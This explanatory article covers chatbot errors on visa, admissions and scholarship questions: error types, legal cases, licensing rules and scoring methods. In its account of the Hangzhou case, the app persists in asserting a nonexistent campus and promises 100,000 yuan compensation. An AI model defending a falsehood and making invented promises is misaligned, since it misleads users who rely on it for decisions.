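# Wrong and Outdated Answers from AI Advisers on Admissions, Visas and Scholarships: How They Are Measured and Reduced

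## What counts as a wrong answer to an administrative question?

An administrative question is one whose answer an authority has set by rule, such as whether a traveller needs a visa, which documents a study permit requires, whether a three-year degree is enough for a particular course, or who may apply for a scholarship. In the 2000s people began taking such questions to search engines and government websites instead of advice bureaus and telephone lines. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how they now take many of them to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot's answers come from a language model, and some are wrong. It may name a scholarship that nobody offers, quote last year's fee, or give a correct rule but omit the condition that decides the asker's case. A remedy that works for one of these errors may not work for another.

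### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. To answer a question, the program calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't include looking up a rule, so it can produce either a correct visa fee or an invented one, and both read equally well.

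A model is trained only on text written before a certain date, called the training cutoff. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of made-up content in model answers, gives the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. Answers about fees and deadlines that change after the cutoff become wrong in the same way.

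Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, gives the model documents when a user asks a question, without changing the model's weights. Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy (2026), in *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law*, built a typical system for employers who recruit abroad. They cut the legal texts into passages, turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searched for the passages closest to an applicant's profile, and pasted those into the model's instructions. The results of such a system depend heavily on its collection of documents, the knowledge base. The raw file of French legislation still contains repealed articles, which Abtout and colleagues had to filter out first.

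In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on examples from one field, which changes the model's weights. Shportun (2026), in *ImmigrationQA*, used about 16,000 pairs of questions and answers on U.S. immigration law. Because the new knowledge is stored in the weights, the model cannot consult an updated source when somebody asks a question. Fine-tuning can bring the model's knowledge up to a later date, but it does not keep that knowledge current afterward.

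### Five kinds of error

Answers about admissions, visas and scholarships go wrong in at least these ways:

- An invented fact: the chatbot recommends a degree programme that the university has never offered.
- An outdated rule: it gives the old fee for a U.S. travel authorisation after the government has raised it.
- An omission: it answers that a traveller needs no visa and leaves out the authorisation that the traveller needs instead.
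- An added requirement: it lists travel insurance among the documents for a study permit, though no official source asks for it.
- A true rule applied to the wrong person: it explains France's ordinary work permit, correctly, to an Algerian, who comes under a separate treaty.

The invented programme and the superfluous insurance are hallucinations in the usual sense of statements that a model presents as fact but that are false or lack support in the sources they should rest on. The old fee is harder to classify because it was once correct and may still be online. Visit The USA, a tourism-promotion site, lists $21 for the authorisation, while Visagov's *Travel Requirements for Puerto Rico*, from a private agency that sells help with the form, gives $40.27 for 2026. Bang and colleagues argue that an answer which matches the training data, and is wrong only because the world has changed, should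 not count as a hallucination. That label can be disputed, but it is useful to treat outdated answers separately because they need a different remedy. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will invent less, but it may not be unsure about an outdated fee, which may have plenty of support in the training text. To correct that fee, the model needs newer information.

Added requirements are an easy error to underrate. Daitx and Amar (2025) call this over-specification in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, a test by the student-recruitment company ApplyBoard. For example, the reference answer lists documents A and B, and the AI's answer adds a plausible C and D. A student who follows such an answer will still have everything necessary, so the error is harmless unless an extra item costs money or is a condition the student cannot meet.

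Misapplied rules are probably the hardest errors to spot, because everything in the answer may be true for some other applicant. For Algerians, a 1968 Franco-Algerian agreement takes precedence over the general French immigration code, and the permits have different names and conditions. Abtout and colleagues found that models confused the two sets of rules. The smaller of their two models also tended to default to the most common permits for foreign workers, even for citizens of other EU countries, who need no permit.

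### The flight to Puerto Rico

In August 2025, a ChatGPT answer that left out a travel requirement became international news. Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid, a Spanish couple, had planned a trip to Puerto Rico to see the singer Bad Bunny. Airline staff told them that they could not board without an ESTA, an approval that travellers obtain online through the U.S. Electronic System for Travel Authorization, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*. In a video from the airport, Caldass said she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and the answer was no. The video had passed six million views by 16 August, when The Olive Press published *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025).

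The answer was true but incomplete. Puerto Rico is a U.S. territory, and the mainland's entry rules apply there. The U.S. State Department's *Visa Waiver Program* lists Spain among the countries whose citizens may visit for up to 90 days, for tourism or business, without a visa. But they must have an approved ESTA before they board.

The chatbot's share of the blame is less certain than the headlines suggest. The only evidence of its answer is Caldass's own account, since neither NDTV nor Gulf News reproduces the conversation. Readers therefore can't check the exact wording of the question or whether the answer mentioned the ESTA further down. Ata is careful on this point in the Gulf News report, *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, writing that ChatGPT "allegedly" omitted the detail. Ata also reports that the couple eventually reached Puerto Rico.

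If the account is accurate, a bare "no" left out something the couple needed to know. The State Department makes an ESTA a condition of travelling without a visa, and somebody who asks about a visa before a flight wants to know what they need to board the plane. Some commenters replied that the couple may have asked the wrong question, since they asked about a visa and an ESTA is not one. But a travel agent who gave the same one-word answer would have advised them badly.

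### Wrong by the documents, wrong by the world

An answer can be checked against the rule in force or against the documents given to the model. Factual accuracy is agreement with the rule. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the documents support, whether or not the documents are correct. An answer can therefore be accurate but unfaithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), this happens if the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the correct year.

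A less artificial example comes from the tourism site Discover Puerto Rico, whose list of frequently asked questions says of travel documents, "You will need an approved visa and a valid passport". A chatbot that retrieved this page and repeated it to Caldass would have been faithful to its source but wrong. It could have correctly told her to get an ESTA only by being unfaithful to the page.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single scheme for such cases. In this scheme, every test assumes a reference world (whatever the tester takes as true), a view (the part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when two disagree). Together these determine whether each claim in an answer counts as true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

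For a visa question, the natural reference world is the law in force on the day of travel, as it applies to that traveller, and the natural policy ranks the government above a tourism site. The scheme is useful because it makes these choices explicit, but its definition of "hallucination" does not cover omissions. The answer that reportedly left the couple at the airport, "You do not need a visa", makes one claim, which is true for an ordinary Spanish tourist, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. Testers have to check for omissions separately, by asking what a complete answer would have contained. Added requirements are difficult to classify for a different reason. If the official checklist doesn't mention insurance, the claim that a student must buy it is classed as unknown, unless the tester decides that the checklist is complete and that insurance is therefore not required.

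The terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination cover part of this, but researchers disagree on what they mean. In the older usage, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document. An extrinsic one adds something that can't be confirmed or refuted from the source and may well be true. Bang and colleagues redefine intrinsic as inconsistent with the text supplied with the question, and extrinsic as inconsistent with the model's training data. Daitx and Amar class a contradiction of curated references as extrinsic in their paper's introduction, but as intrinsic when they describe their test, where they adopt Bang and colleagues' scheme.

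The choice of definition can change which errors a study counts. If the chatbot that gave the student-permit answer had a checklist that does not mention insurance, the unnecessary insurance is an extrinsic error in the older usage and an intrinsic one in Daitx and Amar's test. A study that reports only one of the two types may therefore count the error or miss it, depending on whose definition it follows. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across such tests is partly comparing definitions. When reading any published hallucination rate, it is safer to ask what the testers checked the answers against.

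### Why these questions are hard

The Spanish traveller in the earlier example could need a visa if just one fact about her were different. She generally needs one if she has been in Cuba at any time since 12 January 2021. She also needs one if she holds Cuban as well as Spanish nationality, plans to stay longer than 90 days, or will take a course for credit, though she can take a two-day cooking class without one. None of these facts appears in the question "Do I need a visa for Puerto Rico?", so a chatbot that answers without asking about them is in effect guessing them.

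Questions about studying abroad involve more conditions, because the university and the programme have their own rules in addition to the government's. Daitx and Amar point out that a single student question can involve immigration law, academic prerequisites, language tests and proof of funds, so an answer can be right on most of them and still miss the threshold that matters. Even small details vary. An Algerian applying for a French residence certificate must show proof of address less than three months old, while the usual limit for other permits is six months.

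Another difficulty is that the correct answer depends on an official source. On most factual subjects, agreement among many independent sources is good evidence. Majithia and colleagues argue that for public services only one source can settle the question, in their case the British government's website, and that the open web adds a risk of false or outdated text. Shportun gives an example where general knowledge differs from the official answer. Asked when the Vietnam hostilities ended according to U.S. immigration regulations, the fine-tuned model answered 30 April 1975, the day Saigon fell. That date is defensible as history, but the reference answer, which an immigration officer would have to apply, is 15 October 1978.

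Even when a single authority sets a rule, the rule may be hard to read or spread across several texts. British government pages carry chains of conditions (if you are under 18, and if you are not a British citizen) because they address everybody. In France the answer may lie in a bilateral agreement, the immigration code, the employment code or the public-service portal, and a local prefecture may add requirements. Abtout and colleagues gave six people a shared guideline and a fixed set of official sources, and asked them to work out the right permit and documents for invented applicants. Their agreement was only moderate, and the team had to revise one definition halfway through. Since careful people can disagree even with the sources open, some of the "errors" in any test of chatbots will be disagreements about the rule.

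The rules also change. Shportun marked 47.6% of the training examples as time-sensitive, but that figure is rough because an automatic check marked any answer that contained a year, a fee, a form number or a legal citation. The 1978 date would be marked, for example, though it is unlikely to change. Fees and form editions do change, and Majithia and colleagues expected their own reference answers to start going out of date almost as soon as they released them.

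People asking these questions cannot easily notice such errors, because they do not know the rule and an answer with a missing condition looks just like a complete one. Majithia and colleagues add that users seldom clearly understand how fallible these systems are, and describe the likely harm as "invisible". Caldass discovered the error at the airport, but a student who is wrongly told that a scholarship is closed to applicants from her country will probably not apply, and may never learn that the answer was false.

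## What does a wrong answer cost, and who is responsible for it?

Public evidence of harm comes almost entirely from people who found out that an answer was wrong and said so. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* reports that Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference in 2025 because ChatGPT had told him he did not need a visa for Chile. This source is an entry in a public register of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. Matt Thistlethwaite, Australia's assistant minister for foreign affairs, retold the story on the radio in August 2026, attributing it to what the traveller had shared on social media (ministry transcript, DFAT, *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily*, 2026). Neither account quotes the question Pollard asked. The same weakness affects the case of the Spanish couple bound for Puerto Rico.

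The University of Oxford's *ChatGPT / Copilot and other AI tools are not appropriate sources*, a notice from the team that handles staff visas, mentions "a number of cases" and describes two. One person was told by an AI tool that a particular funder was on the endorsed list for the Global Talent visa, a route used by researchers. Another was told that their job was on the shortage occupation list, which eased the conditions for a Skilled Worker visa. The team's specialists judged both answers wrong. They say that both people were disappointed, but not whether they lost a fee, a job offer or only time.

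The most serious consequence on record is hypothetical and comes from *Using AI to help with your visa application* (2026), for which the Scottish law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (MFMac) put immigration questions to several AI models. One model answered that the spouse of a British national can apply for citizenship after three years in the UK. This is true, but the spouse must already hold indefinite leave to remain (permission to stay without a time limit), which usually takes five years to get. A spouse who applied for citizenship instead of indefinite leave could become an overstayer, and would then have to live outside the UK for 12 months before returning. Another model said that a child born in the UK can apply for citizenship once a parent has indefinite leave. This is also true, but applying does not extend the child's current permission, which can run out while the family waits.

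Both answers are omissions. The firm worked out what would happen to someone who followed them, but does not report a client who did. In the same article, it advertises a fixed-fee service for checking applications that people have prepared themselves. Still, anyone can check the legal steps it describes, and it credits the models with more accurate document lists than in its earlier tests.

The harm from an error seems to depend more on whether the person can undo the step they took than on how wrong the answer was. The couple without a travel authorisation eventually got to Puerto Rico, but someone who has overstayed can't regain their lost status by filling in the right form a day later.

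Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they include neither the number of wrong answers nor the total number of answers. Oxford's team hears from people whose plans went wrong, but not from people who never discover the error, and a researcher whom Copilot advised correctly has no reason to write in. Thistlethwaite cites a May 2026 survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, in which about one in three had used AI to plan overseas travel. But they used it for things like itineraries, destination ideas and budgets, and he gives no figure for visa questions. The news story about Pollard doesn't show whether chatbots misled one Australian about a visa that year or several hundred.

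### A refund that the airline did not offer

The best-documented loss concerns an air fare. It is relevant because many questions about scholarships and visas are also about who qualifies and by when they must apply.

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page of the site with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the discounted fare was about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it later.

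Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada owed this duty because of the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer.

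Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust its page on bereavement travel more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on a clause in its contract terms, but it had not supplied the text.

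The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages and C$812.02 in all, with interest and fees. (Two slips in addition leave the award C$20 below what the decision's own itemised fares would give.)

Meghan Higgins, a disputes lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, says the decision's effect is confined to the case itself, though she expects courts to look to the business that deploys a chatbot when something goes wrong. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place some weeks before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

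### A campus that the university did not have

The Chinese case, which concerned university admissions, had the opposite outcome. The fullest account is Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a provincial legal newspaper. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university, and the app gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, its reply again stated that the campus existed and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if this was wrong. After he pasted in admissions information from the university's own website, the app's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

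English-language reports differ on what the error was. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an invented campus, while Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes an incorrect campus address. The Chinese report supports Sixth Tone's version because it says the app kept stating that the campus existed, which would be unlikely if the dispute had been about the address.

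They also disagree about the date. Gowling's lawyer puts the dismissal in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives December 2025 and cites a notice the court published on 29 December. According to the notice's title, the judgment had already taken effect, so January cannot be right. The judgment was still not public in February 2026, and everything known about its reasoning comes from summaries.

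The court first considered whether the promise of 100,000 yuan bound the company. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a binding declaration, so a model cannot. The company had not used the app to announce any such offer, and had done nothing to suggest that it would be bound by whatever the app generated. The court also found that ordinary business practice does not give a user grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.

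The judges then had to decide whether Liang needed to prove fault. If a chatbot were a product, its maker would be liable for a defect however careful it had been. The court classed it as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose or workable quality standard, that wrong information is not normally highly dangerous in itself, and that the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate. It added that liability without fault could hold back the industry.

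How much care the company owed depended on the content. Providers have a strict duty to keep out illegal material. They must also tell users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning when major interests are at stake. For ordinary accuracy, they need only take the technical measures usual in the industry, and the court gave retrieval-augmented generation as an example. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval. The court therefore found no fault, even though the app had kept defending a claim about a campus that one look at the university's website would have disproved.

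Liang also failed to prove a loss. He said he had missed his chance to apply and spent money checking the facts and pursuing the claim, but he gave the court no evidence of either. The judges concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions. Neither side appealed.

### Why one claim succeeded and the other failed

The Canadian and Chinese cases were both decided on fault, not strict liability. Air Canada lost and the Chinese developer won, each under a standard of reasonable care. The decision-makers expected different levels of care, largely because of who was speaking and what they were speaking about.

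Air Canada wrote its own bereavement policy, so it could check the chatbot's answers against a page it controlled and change either one. The Chinese developer's system answered questions on any subject its users raised, and the campus in this case belonged to another institution. CTILS reports that the court considered it technically infeasible to check all such output for accuracy, a reason that would not apply to one airline's refund rules.

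The operator's role also affects whether it is reasonable to rely on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's site is accurate and another is not. A judge of the Hangzhou court, writing in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, told the public to treat chatbots as aids for writing and finding information, and to check what they produce. Both views make sense in their own settings. An airline is the authority on its fares, so a customer who asks the airline has already asked the right source.

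The contrast is still weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Liang would probably have lost under the Canadian test as well, because he spotted the error during the conversation and could not show that it had caused him any loss. Second, Air Canada defended itself poorly. It sent an employee to argue the case, gave no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, and left out the contract clause it relied on, whereas the Hangzhou developer documented its precautions. The Canadian case might have been close if the airline had prepared better.

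A harder case would be an applicant who believed the campus existed, put it on the form and lost a university place. The loss would be real, but in Hangzhou the applicant would still have to show that the company had been careless. The applicant could argue that the company breached its duty to warn users when major interests are at stake. However, the court accepted general notices, even though choosing a university might seem to involve such interests.

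Lawyers in England expect roughly the same division of responsibility. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, released a legal statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that a business can't escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* adds that an organisation may be liable if it presents the chatbot as speaking for it, or states or implies that the answers are accurate. A university, ministry or city that puts a chatbot on its own website, as New York City has done, is therefore much closer to Air Canada's position than to the Hangzhou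 developer's.

The statement is an opinion about how judges would rule, and it has little legal authority to draw on. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf. It adds that a court could reduce a careless user's damages, though this is less likely for a private person than for a business. Claims that don't depend on proving fault would mostly fail, because the strict liability regime for defective products generally does not cover standalone software, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The Law Commission is reviewing that regime.

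The developers' position is weakest where it relies on the word "unforeseeable", because a company that offers the public a general assistant can easily foresee that people will ask it about visas. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, argues that a firm which markets its chatbot as an intelligent assistant may well owe its customers a duty of care, under the principles that the UK Supreme Court applies to human advisers. He concedes that no court has settled the question, and he finds only one decision that directly addresses it, Moffatt's.

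### Advice that requires a licence

A human adviser who told Pollard or the hypothetical spouse the same things might have needed a licence. In the UK, section 84 of the *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999* allows only qualified persons to provide immigration advice or services, and anyone else who does so commits a crime. According to the Immigration Advice Authority's practice note *Immigration Assistance* (2025), an organisation may publish general information about the rules without registering. It is giving advice once it offers an opinion on what a particular person should do, based on what that person has told it.

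In the note's examples, a librarian may help a man install the app that checks his partner's identity document. If he then asks whether the couple's periods of living apart will count against them, the librarian must send him to a registered adviser. People ask chatbots this kind of question and include details of their own lives.

It is doubtful whether the act applies to a chatbot's developer, because it covers advice given in the UK. In one of the note's examples, a student in Belfast finds an advice firm in Dublin. The firm does not need to register as long as its staff do not meet her in Northern Ireland, so she is not protected by the regulator's checks on competence. A company that runs its chatbot from California could argue that it does not need to register either. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the Australian regulator OMARA, is firmer. It states that the ban on unlicensed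 immigration assistance has no exemption for information generated through AI, and that a person who provides such assistance in Australia through AI may commit an offence, "depending on the circumstances". It does not state whether that person could be the company behind the model.

Responsibility is much clearer for human advisers who use these tools. Registered migration agents in Australia remain responsible for inaccurate information they pass on, whatever its source. Legal Futures' *Tribunal* reports that Raphael Folarin cited court cases invented by ChatGPT when he challenged the UK regulator's refusal to register him as an immigration adviser. The tribunal saw a risk that he would be equally careless with clients' cases.

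Applicants who use a chatbot without an adviser have nobody to share the responsibility with. A practice notice in effect at Canada's refugee and immigration tribunal since 7 September 2026 explicitly makes parties responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, including documents they produced or translated with AI (Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, *IRB issues new practice notice on the use of AI*).

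In Britain, universities may advise their own students on immigration without registering, but they must follow the regulator's code of standards. If a university let a chatbot answer students' immigration questions, the chatbot's answers would presumably have to meet the code too. The act doesn't cover advice on access to education unless it affects a person's immigration status, so someone who recommends the wrong course or scholarship breaks no licensing rule.

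The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* also forbids the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The clause gives legal and medical advice as examples, and individual immigration advice in the UK seems to fit. It restricts what users may do with the service but doesn't specify what ChatGPT will answer. A company that built an unlicensed visa adviser on OpenAI's model would clearly break the rule. It is less clear that a traveller breaks it by asking about their own trip, since they are receiving advice rather than providing it.

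Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users. The two rulings suggest that this would have mixed success. The Hangzhou court gave weight to warnings but wanted them where users would see them, and few people open a policy document. Air Canada had to pay even though the answer itself included a link to the correct rule.

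## How is a wrong answer detected and scored?

To test a chatbot on visa or admissions questions, testers collect questions, establish the correct answer to each, and put the questions to the model. They then split each reply into atomic claims (the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own), check every claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. Some methods grade the reply as a whole instead. Most recent tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, because human checkers are slow and expensive. How each step is done can change the final score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

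### Where the questions come from

The best test questions come from people who needed an answer, and can be collected from admissions office emails, chat logs or advisers' notes. Daitx and Amar took theirs from ApplyBoard's advising work. Real questions include the asker's misunderstandings, such as when a traveller who needs an ESTA asks about a visa. They also tend to contain personal details, which makes them hard to publish. ApplyBoard's set is internal, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

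Majithia and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write the questions instead. They collected 2,781 pages from the British government's website and told Qwen to invent people who might ask about each page, which gave them 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. Machine-written questions tend to be grammatically stiff and full of keywords, while people ramble and leave things out, so the team modelled the style on posts from Reddit and other forums.

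Style is probably the easiest loss to repair. Qwen was told to ask only about definite information and to answer only from the page it was given, which more or less rules out questions that no page answers and questions that need two pages. The mix of questions is also artificial, because each page gets about nine however many people need it. The invented people can be odd. In one published example, an employer under 18 asks the tax authority for help with an employee's refund. The published prompt also tells the tested model the asker's age, region and income, which a real chatbot would often have to ask for.

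### Fixing the correct answer

Majithia and colleagues grade responses against a reference answer written by Qwen rather than against the government page. The judge therefore doesn't have to work out which of the page's conditions apply to the asker, but the method assumes, as the team acknowledges, that each reference answer perfectly represents the relevant facts. If Qwen left out a condition, a model isn't penalized for omitting it too, and mentioning it counts as an unsupported claim. At least one published reference answer is muddled. Qwen wrote that a refund typically takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the applicant supplies bank details.

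Daitx and Amar use government pages, university requirements and ApplyBoard's own articles for rules that change often, all frozen on one date. Freezing the sources makes the comparison between models fair because each is tested against the same rules, but the score measures accuracy only on that date.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measures how incomplete reference answers affect the grading of general-knowledge questions. Of 624 answers, grading by the reference alone wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly because the reference had gaps. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. The paper also tests giving the judge independent facts in addition to the reference. On 26 answers that people considered correct but the reference labels marked wrong, judges with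 only the reference averaged about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

### Grading the answer as a whole

Daitx and Amar label each answer correct, partial or wrong. Suppose a student asks whether a certain passport allows entry to two countries without a visa. The answer is correct only if it matches both countries' current rules, partial if it gets one right and is vague about the other, and wrong if it promises visa-free entry where the rules require a visa. Advisers can understand these labels at once, and a mostly right answer does not fail because of one trivial flaw.

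The weakness of Daitx and Amar's scale is its middle label, "partial." For a study-permit checklist, they count an answer as partial if it omits proof of funds and wrong if it omits the passport. But a student who follows the first answer would lack a required document, while most people planning to study abroad already know they need a passport. An answer is also partial if it covers everything required but adds irrelevant information about housing. A high share of partial answers may therefore mean that a model omits conditions or that it includes irrelevant material, and these problems need different fixes.

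Another approach measures how closely the wording resembles the reference. The best-known tool, *BERTScore* (2019), uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. The method handles synonyms well, but the paper that introduced it noted that it has difficulty detecting factual errors.

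Numbers are a particular problem for BERTScore, and fees and deadlines are mostly numbers. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *FinNuE* that two sentences differing only in whether revenue rose by 2% or 20% score 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. BERTScore also rated 4% and 40% as more alike (0.976) than 3.56% and 4% (0.964). The software that prepares the text splits 3.56 into pieces, and the matching does not treat 40 as ten times 4. When they compared pairs of sentences from different contexts, BERTScore picked the pair with the closer numbers 48% of the time under one set of changes, no better than chance. It did much better within a single sentence, where it ranked the nearest number above the farthest in 83% to 92% of cases.

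Negation causes a similar problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which such scores stayed high after a sentence was negated. "You need a visa" and "You do not need a visa" differ only by a negation. A high score shows that an answer resembles the reference, but the answer can still be wrong. In one experiment with synthetic advising dialogues, BERTScore and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

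### Checking claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, and a second group looked up every fact in Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so a single verdict per sentence would often have been unfair. The score of an answer is simply:

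supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

The model's FActScore is its average score over the questions it answered. It relies on three assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. These hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but all three hold less well for immigration rules, as the disagreements in the French permit test suggest.

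FActScore also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession. For the Spanish couple, "You do not need a visa" would likewise score 100% despite what it omits.

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to systems that retrieve documents. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved documents to calculate a faithfulness score. Like FActScore, this score does not account for omissions.

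For their second measure, answer relevance, a language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. The program then calculates how similar each one is to the real question (the cosine between their lists of numbers) and averages the results. By design, the score does not depend on whether the answer is factually correct. Es and colleagues intend the measure to penalise incomplete answers, but it would probably miss the kind of incompleteness that matters most here. Given the answer "You do not need a visa for Puerto Rico", the model would write the original question, "Do I need a visa for Puerto Rico?", so the answer should score near the top.

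Ragas matched human judgments of which of two answers was more faithful in 95% of comparisons, and of which was more relevant in 78%. These tests were fairly easy. They used questions about 50 Wikipedia pages, and for faithfulness, ChatGPT had written one answer with access to the page and the other without it.

Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, trained a small model to label answers sentence by sentence. It decides whether a sentence contains a checkable fact, finds the relevant passage in the reference document, then labels the sentence as supported, contradictory or unverifiable. Separating contradictory from unverifiable sentences is valuable for visa advice, where contradicting the official checklist is usually worse than adding something it doesn't mention. The score is the percentage of all sentences that are contradictory or unverifiable. The total includes sentences without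 facts, so polite filler lowers the apparent error rate. Daitx and Amar, who use ANAH v2, describe it as labelling units smaller than sentences, so their version may differ from the original.

The ANAH-v2 model labelled 89.55% of sentences correctly in its own test on general topics such as celebrities and historical events. This accuracy is unlikely to carry over to immigration rules. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors across many tasks, finds that fine-tuned detectors often get much worse on text unlike their training data. Performance drops less for general models that are simply prompted to look for errors and that reason before deciding.

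*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports that easy tests can make detectors look better than they are. All five detectors it examined scored above 0.8 on the older HaluEval benchmark, where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. None reached 0.7 on more realistic tests of retrieval systems. In one of those tests, their scores fell by a further 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, as official guidance easily can.

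Daitx and Amar also combine their measures into one "hallucination" figure but give no formula for it. The published figure matches the plain average of the ANAH v2 score, one minus faithfulness, and one minus relevance to two decimals for nine of their 14 models, and is within 0.03 of it for the other five. If they calculated it this way, an answer that rambles gets a higher "hallucination" score even if it says nothing false.

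### Precision, recall and F1@K

Majithia and colleagues add a measure of completeness. They first set aside replies in which the model declined to answer, using a small classifier that wrongly removed about one valid answer in 150. The classifier's categories have no place for a reply that asks the user for more information, though for the Puerto Rico question that might be the best reply. A language model then splits each remaining reply into claims and checks them against the facts in the reference answer. If the reference has K facts, and the reply makes M claims of which S are supported, then:

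- precision = S ÷ M
- recall = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- excess length = M − K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low unless both are high.

Suppose the reference for a study permit lists six facts: the student needs a passport, a letter of acceptance, proof of funds, an application form, a biometrics receipt and, if the authorities ask for one, a police certificate. A chatbot makes ten claims, of which five match the reference and five, such as a demand for travel insurance, do not. Precision is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50, recall is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, F1@K is 0.625 and the excess length is +4.

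These scores do not depend on which fact is missing. The chatbot gets 0.63 whether it omits the police certificate, which few applicants may need, or the proof of funds, which everybody needs.

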